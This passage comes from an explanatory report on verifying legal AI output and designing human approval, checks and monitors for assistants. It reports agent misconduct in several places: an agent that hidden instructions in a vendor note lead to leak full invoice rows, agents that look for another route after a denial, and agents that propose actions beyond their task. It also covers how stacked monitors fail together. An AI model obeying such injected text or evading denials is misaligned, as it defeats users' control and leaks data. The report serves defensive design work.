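| GPT-5 | 63.1% | 82.8% | 47.6% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.5% | 65.3% | 20.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38.7% | 59.8% | 27.8% | 38.0% |

GPT-5 found most of the errors, but more than half of its flags were wrong. It was much better at finding some types of error than others.

| Error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
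|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100.0% | 90.3% | 96.8% |
| Mismatched name | 97.1% | 85.3% | 94.1% |
| Wrong page | 18.2% | 16.4% | 25.5% |
| Misquotation | 82.6% | 67.4% | 32.6% |
| Misrepresented content | 84.0% | 55.7% | 49.6% |

Even Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model, caught nearly all the errors that a lookup alone can reveal. The models differed more on errors that required reading the opinion, and GPT-5 spent nearly half its steps searching the text of opinions it had already found. None of them could check page numbers reliably. Free databases usually lack the official page numbers, which publishers supply to paying subscribers, so a more capable model wouldn't solve this.

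GPT-5's overall recall of 82.8% is probably slightly overstated. Weighting its recall for each error type by how often that type occurs in the dataset gives about 78%. The scoring formula may explain the difference, since it counts two matching flags on the same error twice. The result for misrepresented content may also be overstated. More than half of those errors seem to come from the 300 model-written statements, 86% of which are wrong, so a model that readily flags errors would do well on them.

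The low precision matters more to a law firm, because about a quarter of the citations in the dataset are faulty and a careful firm's drafts should contain far fewer errors. If the test excerpts had the same mix as the whole dataset, GPT-5 raised roughly three false flags for every ten correct citations. At that rate, in a brief with 50 citations, one of them wrong, it would raise about 15 false flags alongside the real one. That is too many for a check that blocks answers, but a lawyer who would otherwise check all 50 might still save time.

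The agent also wasted many of its steps. The typical excerpt had only two citations, yet GPT-5 averaged 16.9 steps and hit the 30-step limit in 36.7% of excerpts. It repeated an identical citation lookup in almost a third of excerpts. Of the non-existent cases, mismatched names and misquotations that GPT-5 missed, the researchers traced a quarter to the step limit. A deployer can avoid some of this by having an ordinary program look up every citation once, then giving the model the results and the opinions to read.

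The check also found more than ten mistakes by human lawyers in the original briefs. One lawyer had cited "216 F.3d 659" for a case at 276 F.3d 659. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and later models may well read opinions more accurately and raise fewer false alarms.

### When a database has no record of a case

A failed lookup doesn't prove that the assistant invented the case. CourtListener had no record of 2,854, or about 10%, of the 27,949 different citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected. Most of the missing citations used numbers assigned by the commercial services Westlaw and Lexis, which sell access to decisions that may never appear in a printed reporter.

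The test excerpts included 129 such citations, all of them genuine. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly flagged 85 of them, apparently because it treated a missing record as evidence that the citation was made up. GPT-5 flagged 31. It searched elsewhere for many of the others and confirmed some of them (24 according to the paper's main text, 41 according to its appendix).

One of these was "1996 WL 451054", a Westlaw number that returned nothing on CourtListener. GPT-5 searched the web and found a court document in a civil rights archive with the same number and a matching party name. This confirmed that the case existed, but not that it supported the sentence in the brief.

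A better database would remove only some of the false flags. By the same rough estimate, the 31 citations account for about a tenth of GPT-5's false flags, so most of the rest must have other causes.

The lookup should therefore have three possible results. If the name and number match, the citation goes on to the next check. If the number belongs to another case, the software can send the draft back for revision. If there is no record, the software should try a second source, preferably a commercial database, and then mark the citation "not confirmed" for a lawyer to look up. The software should never present this citation to the junior lawyer as a confirmed case or report it as a fake.

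A missing record is stronger evidence that a case does not exist when the free database is nearly complete. Canada's CanLII covers courts across the country, with few gaps after 2001, and one Canadian tribunal has said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". However, the site did not allow automated agents when Liu and colleagues wrote their summary, so a person had to do the search.

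### Overruled decisions and other jurisdictions

A citation can be free of all five errors and still mislead a client. The Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* allowed states to regulate abortion as long as they didn't impose an "undue burden", but the court overruled it in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports that a LexisNexis research tool gave the *Casey* standard as current law. The case exists, and an exact quotation from the right page would support the claim, so the answer would pass a lookup, a quotation check and a support check.

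To catch this, the software needs a citator, a service that records how later decisions have treated each case. Commercial citators have existed for decades but require a subscription. Hicks writes that the Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener, is building a free one and testing it on examples labelled by more than 80 volunteers with legal expertise. CourtListener's citation lookup shows that a case exists and where to read it, but not how later decisions have treated it.

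Briefs written by stronger models still need to be checked with a citator. Hicks describes recent research by Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that relied on decisions a court had set aside. They also conceded points that their client didn't need to give up. No citation check would find these unnecessary concessions, because every case in the brief might be real and correctly described.

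A citator's warning still needs interpretation, since a court may reject one part of a decision and leave the rest intact. If a later case overruled an old decision only on how to calculate damages, the bakery can still rely on the old decision's treatment of late delivery. The software can withhold a case that a court has overruled completely and send partial warnings to a judge along with the later opinion. If the judge can't tell which part the warning affects, a lawyer should decide.

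Decisions from the wrong jurisdiction cause problems for the search as well as the check. Magesh and colleagues point out that similar wording is a poor guide in law, because the applicable rule can change with the state and the year. A Texas decision about late deliveries of flour might match the junior lawyer's question almost perfectly. But if New York law governs the contract, a New York court may find the Texas decision persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

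A fixed rule can handle much of this if the document store records the court, state and date of each decision. The software compares these with the governing law named in the contract and the dates of the deliveries. It shouldn't automatically discard decisions from elsewhere, because lawyers cite them when their own courts haven't settled a point. It can require the assistant to write "a Texas court held" rather than "the law is", and to put any New York decisions first.

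### Commercial legal research tools

Vendors once claimed that products searching their own legal databases were free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford, tested this with more than 200 questions and checked the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. Between 17% and 33% of answers, depending on the product, contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

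The study refuted the advertising, but it covers products from when GPT-4 was the natural comparison. People still quote its 17% to 33% range as if it applied to current tools, as UNC Law Library did in 2026. The figures also include much more than invented cases, so they can't be compared with the 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

There is little newer evidence about specific products. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) lists the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools among those named in court incidents up to December 2025, but doesn't give a rate of errors per use. *Found a benchmark report on GPT sol, Harvey and Lucio AI*, a forum post by an anonymous guest, quotes scores of 39.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Harvey from a benchmark on Singapore law. It doesn't explain what the scores measure, so they are a poor basis for choosing a product. A firm would learn more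 by testing a trial version with its own questions.

It should also find out which checks the product runs. In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed her AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations internally. She was wrong, and non-existent authorities appeared across eight court filings. An assistant can prevent this misunderstanding by showing the result of each check next to the citation, for example "exists: confirmed in Westlaw; still good law: not checked".

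### Statutes, regulations and contracts

The Princeton and Phala benchmarks both use US court decisions, but models also invent legislation. In November 2025 the tribunal that decided the Air Canada case found that a lawyer had cited a non-existent "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act", according to an entry in Charlotin's database. At least 25 cases in England and Wales had problems with AI tools in 2026, some involving non-existent statutes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026).

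A similar sequence of checks should work for these texts, although there is much less evidence of how well it works. The law firm could run the checks in this order and stop when one fails.

| Check | Statute or regulation | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Find the exact section in the official text | Find the signed document in the client's file |
| Is this the right version? | Use the text in force on the relevant date | Apply every amendment in order |
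| Does it apply? | Compare the place, the people and the kind of transaction | Compare the parties and the clause's own conditions |
| Are the quoted words there? | Search the text | Search the text |
| Does it support the claim? | Read the section with its definitions and exceptions | Read the clause with its definitions and any clauses that limit it |
| Has something else changed its effect? | Look for court decisions that strike it down or interpret it | Look for waivers, side letters and later agreements |

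The lookup has to confirm that the individual paragraph exists. When Magesh and colleagues tested Westlaw's tool, it attributed a statement about deadlines to a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. A program that confirmed only the title of the rules would have accepted the citation.

A change to a statute can take effect months after the legislature passes it, and a regulation may apply to large companies before smaller ones. An ordinary program can compare the effective dates with the date of the client's transaction.

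Contracts have no public database or citator, so the only place to look is the firm's own file. A failed search may mean that nobody scanned the amendment, or that it sits in a folder the junior lawyer can't open. The right verdict after a failed search is therefore "not confirmed", as with court decisions.

Suppose the assistant claims in a draft that the bakery can end the contract now because of the late deliveries, and cites clause 12. The signed contract is in the file, no amendment has changed the clause, and the letters show more than the three late deliveries that clause 12 requires. A judge that reads only clause 12 would approve the claim. But another clause gives the supplier a month to fix the problem, so the judge needs that clause too, even if clause 12 doesn't mention it. The software could find it by searching the contract for every clause about breach, notice or termination.

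The final check is the hardest to automate. The bakery could lose its right to end the contract by agreeing over the phone to accept the flour late, and the call could leave no document for the software to find. The assistant can search the letters and call notes for signs of such an agreement. If it finds none, it should tell the junior lawyer to ask the owner.

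## Sending answers and actions to a person for approval

The firm's assistant has drafted an email telling the bakery's owner that she can end the supply contract under clause 12. A partner has to approve the email before it is sent, which takes time, and the junior lawyer has a call with the bakery this afternoon. Approval also adds no protection if the partner doesn't read what they are approving. The firm therefore has to choose which items need a person's attention.

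### What should trigger approval

There are four common reasons to ask a person.

| Reason | Example at the firm | How the software can tell |
|---|---|---|
| A law or professional rule requires it | Advice to a client | The recipient is a client |
| A mistake would do serious harm | A letter ending a three-year contract | The type of document and the sum at stake |
| Nobody can undo the step | An email to the flour supplier | The tool and the recipient |
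| A check is uncertain | A court decision marked "not confirmed" | The check's verdict |

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be reversed. The gate first applies rules that block actions, then rules that allow them, and sends the rest to a person for approval. The firm could block any email that sends the supplier a privileged document, allow the assistant to save a draft in the bakery's file, and hold other outgoing emails for approval. Because the blocking rules run first, an overly broad permission can't override them.

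Uncertainty is the least reliable of the four triggers because it doesn't send an answer to a person when a check gives a wrong result with high confidence. The firm therefore shouldn't rely on this trigger alone for letters that could put a client in breach. How uncertain a check must be before it holds an answer depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

### Purchases above EUR 5,000

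Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, works through the example of an agent that compares quotes and drafts purchase orders for a company. One company rule requires human approval for purchases above EUR 5,000. Koch writes each control as seven elements, which for this rule might be as follows.

| Element | For this rule |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The purchasing agent, on behalf of a named employee |
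| Action | Create a purchase order |
| What it affects | The company's money |
| Condition | The total is above EUR 5,000 |
| Decision | Hold the order and ask a person |
| Evidence | Approval token, requester's identity, time, unalterable log |
| Owner | The head of purchasing |

The EUR 5,000 threshold is illustrative, and no standard prescribes it. The rule suits an automatic gate because the total is available before the software places the order, and "above EUR 5,000" needs no interpretation. The company's rule that supplier rankings should be fair has no such test. Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

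If the software checks each order separately, the agent could place two orders of EUR 3,000 with the same vendor, and neither would need approval. The software can prevent this by adding up recent orders before it applies the threshold.

### One approval, step by step

Before the email tool runs, the software holds the bakery email and tells the junior lawyer which partner has to approve it. If that partner doesn't respond within, say, an hour, the software can ask another partner, but it should never treat silence as approval.

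The reviewer must be able to spot a mistake and be allowed to see the evidence. The firm's IT administrator could approve the request but isn't qualified to judge clause 12. A contracts partner would be qualified, but one who used to represent the flour supplier must not see the bakery's file. The software therefore has to check the reviewer's access too, and it should not let the junior lawyer approve their own request.

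The partner then sees the exact email, its recipient and the reason for the hold, such as "Advice to a client; no evidence that the supplier's month to fix the problem has passed". Clause 12, which gives the supplier that month, appears beside the email, along with the letters about late deliveries. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends quoting the user's original instructions and taking the details of the action from a trusted log, because the agent's own description may be wrong.

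The partner can approve the email, edit it or reject it. The software records the decision with the partner's name, the time, the version of the text and the evidence shown on the screen. A rejection also has to cover other ways of reaching the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents by design look for another way to act after someone denies them permission. For example, an assistant that is not allowed to email the advice might put it in a calendar invitation.

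Finally, the software makes the approval valid only for the email the partner read. It can compute a hash of the recipient, the text and the attachments. A hash is a short code that changes if any character of the input changes. The software computes the hash again just before sending and sends the email only if the two match. If the junior lawyer changes "90 days" to "30 days" after approval, the email goes back to the partner. Approvals should also expire after a while or when someone adds a document to the file, because a new amendment could make the approved email wrong without changing its hash.

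### Approval designs in existing products

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Fifteen of the products use approval prompts while the agent is running. The paper compares the designs on six points.

| Design choice | Options in use or proposed |
|---|---|
| What the person approves | One command, a batch, a whole plan, a change to a file, wider permissions |
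| How far the approval extends | One command, one tool call, one plan, the whole session |
| When the agent pauses | Always, at high risk, on a dangerous pattern, under the user's own rules, at low confidence, on leaving a sandbox |
| How the person can respond | Allow or deny, allow and remember, edit, comment |
| How the product reduces prompts | Remembered approvals, a sandbox, risk screening, approval of plans, no prompts at all |
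| What the person sees | A bare question, the raw command, an explanation of the risk, the changes, a summary with details on request |

A sandbox is an isolated area where an agent can work without affecting anything outside it. Anthropic reports that letting its coding agent, Claude Code, act freely inside a sandbox cut the number of approval prompts by 84%. Sandboxing suits programming better than correspondence, because sending an email always affects someone outside the sandbox. The law firm could still let its assistant search, compare and draft freely, and require approval only for sending.

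The most common way to reduce approval prompts is an "always allow" button. Wang and colleagues warn that each click permanently widens what the agent may do, and few products make it easy to narrow those permissions again. RTBAS, an experimental system, requests approval only for risky actions. In tests, it stopped every targeted attack and lost 2% of its usefulness, but none of the 21 products had adopted its approach.

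Most of these products are for programmers and typically request approval for one command at a time, showing little more than the command. The firm would do better to let the partner edit the bakery email and open the evidence for each sentence.

### The reviewers' workload

Suppose an organisation's assistant writes 5,000 answers a day and its checks hold 4% of them for review. Reviewing those 200 answers at three minutes each takes 10 hours, so the organisation would probably need two reviewers to allow for breaks and absences. If only 1% of the 5,000 answers are unacceptable, the 200 held answers include at most 50 of them, and the reviewers spend at least seven and a half hours on acceptable answers.

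Reviewers' workload depends heavily on the false-block rate. Duddu and colleagues' privacy judge had false-block rates of 4 to 10%. At those rates, 5,000 mostly acceptable answers a day would lead to roughly 200 to 500 needless reviews, or 10 to 25 hours of work.

Delays can be long even when the daily total looks manageable. If 100 of the 200 items arrive evenly between two and four o'clock, a single reviewer finishes 40 by four and the other 60 by seven. The junior lawyer's call with the bakery would be over by then. Urgent items need priority in the queue, and someone other than the model should decide which items are urgent.

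An assistant that drafts replies only on request would spare its reviewers from reading many drafts that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that received no response, and staff used only 19.4% of the drafts.

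### How often reviewers catch mistakes

In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35 to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, and that some edited a draft without fixing its error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

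Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Experience only partly protects against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product that was wrong this often might lose radiologists' trust sooner.

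*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people also defer more when an output is harder to verify. It also finds that explanations of an AI's decision don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The partner should therefore see the contract's wording, since a fluent justification from the model may make a mistake more convincing.

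Hossain and colleagues tested how much it matters what the reviewer is shown. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse it.

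Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four displays.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
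| The same facts, linked to a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing reviewers more information more than halved unsafe approvals and slightly reduced legitimate ones. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of linking them is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two displays was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. In real use, far fewer than half of requests are unsafe, and reviewers who rarely see a bad one may pay less attention.

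Reviewers stopped about three-quarters of the unsafe requests when they had the best display. The physician who audited Masimov and colleagues' cardiology check separated genuine errors from hundreds of false flags, working from the guideline with no patients waiting. Reviewers seem to do well when they have the relevant source in front of them and time to read it.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many approval prompts stop reading them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Vendors may therefore mistake tiredness for trust when users repeatedly approve prompts.

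Some users turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents that work on files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do (some reports involved both). These figures don't give the rate of such accidents, since people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

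Reducing the number of prompts, the usual remedy, may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided on every action. For a second group, Claude Sonnet 5 had allowed routine actions in advance and referred the rest to the participants, including all seven excessive ones. A third group wrote rules beforehand to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action.

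| Who decides | Excessive actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| The model first, then the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| The person's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The model had picked out every excessive action, yet people approved 46% of them. Eight fewer prompts did not make them stricter, although a session lasted only about two minutes, which is too short to tire anyone. The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in that group.

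Some of these approvals were reasonable. Almost everyone allowed a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but harmless. Excluding that call, people who decided on every action approved 32% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% for people who decided after the model did. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rule-writing group alone, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. That group's comparison with people who decided on every action is more reliable than its comparison with people who decided after the model, because only the first remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

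A law firm's partners know their clients' affairs better than these participants knew an imaginary traveller's, but the results show that a check can find a problem and still fail to prevent it if the person it alerts approves a request that looks plausible.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system safely. *EU AI Act human oversight* adds that Article 26 requires deployers to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

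Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. A deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The table shows the position in December 2026, based mainly on the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

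| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Most transparency duties, including informing users | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

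Delays in writing technical standards were one reason for the postponement. By October 2026, only the quality management standard for high-risk systems had been published, so providers still have no official standard for effective oversight.

The European Commission's *AI Act* classifies credit scoring and software that sorts job applications as high-risk. A bank in the EU whose assistant scores loan applicants should therefore prepare for Article 14. An assistant that helps a private firm's lawyers read contracts is probably not high-risk, though professional rules may still require a lawyer to review its work.

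### Accountability and routine approval

Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved because some decisions depend on facts only the user knows, which no improvement in the model can supply. They add that an attack that fools the assistant may also fool a model guarding it. All 21 products in their review keep a person involved in some way.

The argument about missing facts is strong for some decisions. For example, only Joan Petrie can say whether she wants to offer the supplier $40,000. The argument is weaker for routine answers, where the reviewer often has no more information than the software. The products' shared use of approval is also weak evidence that it works, since Wang and colleagues themselves complain that it turns users into "OK-button machines".

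The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) warns that oversight can become a formality, and that adding a person is unlikely by itself to prevent harmful decisions. It cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A partner who has to approve 200 drafts by evening is in that position, because the firm can point to the partner's signature on errors that nobody could expect the partner to have caught.

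A person can be accountable for an assistant without approving each of its answers. Air Canada was liable for its chatbot's reply even though no employee had approved it. A named partner can be accountable for a firm's assistant by deciding what it may send alone, reading a sample of what it sent and answering for the error rate. Individual approval is worth the time for a letter that ends a contract, since the firm sends few of these and the partner can read each one properly. Lawyers can't rely on sampling for court filings, because they have to verify every citation.

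### Making approval more effective

The firm can start by removing decisions that don't need a person. When a rule is precise, blocking an action that breaks it is safer than asking someone to approve it. Hossain and colleagues tested a program that traced where an agent's files came from and blocked actions that broke the user's instructions or lacked enough evidence. It cut unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, but also blocked a little legitimate work. The researchers wrote the test cases themselves, so the program may do worse on a real firm's files. The remaining approval requests should show the sources and the consequence of approving.

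Reviewers also need time and the authority to refuse. A partner who is judged on how fast the queue empties will approve quickly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, training them to recognise typical AI errors, having them practise the work without AI, and flagging low-quality approvals. For example, a partner who approves a three-page letter in four seconds has almost certainly not read it. These suggestions are sensible, but there is much less evidence for them than for the problem they address.

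The firm can test whether review works by planting drafts with known mistakes, such as a letter with the old 30-day notice period. If it adds four of these a day to the 200 drafts that reviewers already see, they will have seen 80 after 20 working days. If they approved 20 of the 80, their miss rate is about 25%, give or take 10 percentage points. The software must recognise the planted drafts and never send them, even after approval. The firm should tell reviewers about the planted drafts, and vary the kinds of error so that reviewers don't learn to look only for wrong dates.

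Planted errors measure only what happens to held items. A partner should also read a random sample of the answers sent without review, because some may contain mistakes that the checks missed.

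## How the checks work together

The junior lawyer's question about the bakery's contract has to pass all the firm's checks. The table shows its path from sign-in to answer, assuming the assistant's first draft contains three mistakes.

| Check | What it finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A lawyer on the bakery's team wants advice on the bakery's case | Allow |
| Permission | The lawyer may read the contract, the amendment and the letters, but not the other client's settlement | Allow the bakery's documents, block the settlement |
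| Support | The draft denies that the supplier may fix the problem first, but the contract gives it a month | Send back for revision |
| Citation | The draft cites the original notice clause for the 90-day period, which comes from the amendment | Send back for revision |
| Legal authority | No database has a record of a decision about accepting late goods | Mark "not confirmed" |
| Confidentiality | The revised draft contains nothing that this reader may not see | Allow |
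| Approval | The answer stays inside the firm | Allow |

The junior lawyer then reads this, with the quoted clause beside each sentence that relies on one:

> Clause 12 gives the bakery grounds to end the contract, because the letters record four late deliveries this year. It should not give notice yet, because the supplier has a month to put things right and the file does not show whether that month has passed. The notice period is 90 days. It would help to ask on this afternoon's call whether anyone at the bakery agreed to accept the late flour, because the bakery could lose this right if they did. One court decision on that point is unconfirmed and should be checked before you rely on it. This answer draws only on documents you can open.

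If the junior lawyer asks the assistant to email this to the bakery's owner, the confidentiality check has to run again for the new reader, and a partner has to approve the email.

### When a correct permission check makes the answer wrong

If a colleague had saved the amendment in a restricted folder because it also sets prices, the permission check would rightly withhold it. The support and citation checks would then pass an answer with the outdated 30-day notice period, and the bakery would give 60 days too little notice even though every check had worked correctly.

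*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) measures this problem with 72 synthetic tasks. In one, the user asks whether a company should go ahead with a deal. The documents the user is allowed to read support going ahead with caution, but a restricted annex records an uninsured liability that should stop the deal. On the 21 due diligence tasks with such a gap, Claude Haiku presented an incomplete answer as complete six times and GPT-4o did so once. Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B never did. Each task gave the models a hint in the form of a tracker document, which in the published example includes a warning that restricted material is excluded. A law firm's files will often contain no such warning.

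A model can give wrong answers more often with incomplete evidence than with none. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites earlier research in which a model's rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% without any documents to 66.1% with insufficient ones.

Tallam wants the assistant to name the missing evidence and the claims it affects, and considers a general disclaimer too weak. But naming a hidden document would reveal that it exists. The firm can base what the assistant discloses on what the user already knows. If a letter in the junior lawyer's own file mentions the amendment, the assistant can name it and mark the notice period as unconfirmed. Otherwise the answer should carry only the standard notice, and the software can privately alert the partner in charge of the matter that a restricted document closely matches the question. Giving every amendment the same access list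 as its contract would also help.

### Redacted evidence, closed files and reviewers without clearance

If a privacy filter removes the dates from the letters, the model can still count four late deliveries. But it can't show that three of them fall in the same year, which clause 12 requires, so the support check will reject a true claim.

Redacting the finished answer instead of the source documents preserves more of the answer but lets more private details through. *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2026) compared the two approaches on 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using GPT-4o mini. When software deleted names, dates and similar details from the cases before the model summarised them, the summaries' overlap in wording with the unredacted versions was 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it deleted them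 from the finished summaries, the overlap was 0.96. On a separate task, an LLM judge scored leakage at 40 out of 100 with early deletion and 57 with late deletion.

Early deletion does less harm than the gap in wording suggests, because a late redaction only edits an existing summary, while an early one makes the model write a new summary. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the scores were 0.82 and 0.86. Still, the firm should run its support and citation checks on the unredacted text, redact afterwards, and then confirm that the remaining sentences still follow from the sources. It can also remove fewer details, since *Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026) found that treating all sensitive details alike may remove information that the answer needs.

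When an answer is forwarded, the new reader may not be able to open the sources it cites. For example, a junior lawyer can open letters in the firm's document store, but a bakery owner who receives the answer by email can't, so she can't use a link to check the claim. The link's title might also disclose confidential information. The software should check each citation against the recipient's access rights and replace any link that fails with a quotation or attachment the recipient is allowed to see. It shouldn't delete the citation and keep the claim, because the recipient would then have no way to check it.

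The reviewer also needs access to every source behind the draft. Before sending a draft for approval, the software can check the sources' access lists and offer the draft only to partners who are on all of them. If no qualified partner is, the draft should wait until the person in charge of the matter decides who should be given access. The reviewer should not be shown a summary of the evidence instead, because it would disclose the same confidential information and might leave out the sentence the reviewer needs.

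### Which check runs first and which verdict wins

The scope and permission checks run before the search. The support, citation and authority checks then run on the full draft. The confidentiality filter runs after them because a rewrite can reintroduce confidential information. The partner approves the text last, so that they read the version that will be sent.

When checks disagree, the stricter result should apply, and no later check should reverse a denial of permission. For example, a partner's approval of an email shouldn't release a document that the access list blocks. A partner who thinks the list is wrong can have it corrected, which leaves a record of the change and covers later requests too.

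The software should limit how many times it revises a draft. Otherwise, the support check might keep flagging the draft for missing delivery dates while the confidentiality filter keeps removing them. After two or three attempts, the software should pass the draft to a person or decline that part of the question.

Referring a case to a person is only safe if someone is there to review it. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, such as deleting a production database. A judge recorded as GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of them if its "review" verdicts, which refer an action to a person, counted as catches, and 9.8% if they didn't.

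### How false blocks add up

Suppose five independent checks each wrongly stop 3% of good answers. The probability that a good answer passes all five is 0.97⁵, or about 0.86, so together they stop about 14%. Of 9,900 good answers, one check would stop 297 and all five would stop about 1,400. To keep the total at 3%, each check could wrongly stop only about 0.6%.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured false blocks from pairs of guard models. Two models that each flagged 1% of harmless requests flagged 1.8% between them, close to the 2% expected if their errors were independent. The researchers then raised both models' thresholds for flagging a request until the pair flagged no more than 1% of harmless requests. Out of 344 requests the pair should have caught, the number it missed rose from 108 to 163. Keeping the old false-block rate after adding a check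 therefore loses some of the protection the new check provides.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on whether the check blocks the answer or sends the draft back for revision. A false refusal leaves the user without an answer, while an unnecessary revision usually delays it by a few seconds. Revision can also make a correct claim wrong, as it did in the cardiology test. The firm can reserve outright blocks for permission and confidentiality problems, and use revision for most problems with support and citations.

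### When the checks share their mistakes

Deployers stack checks, hoping that one will catch what another misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with invented rates. If the model refuses 60% of a certain kind of attack, an input check stops 70% and an output check stops 50%, then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, of those attacks get through. This multiplication is valid only if the three defenses fail independently.

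Yang tested that assumption on four LLM judges and a set of fixed rules made up of 174 text patterns. The table shows two pairs, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 as the judges, though the older Opus 4.8 answered some of the Opus requests.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
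| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two judges together let through nearly five times as many bad actions as multiplication predicts. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checks:

n = ln(share missed by all) / ln(geometric mean of the individual miss rates).

For the two judges, this is ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of a check. The same calculation gives 2.1 for the fixed rules and Opus.

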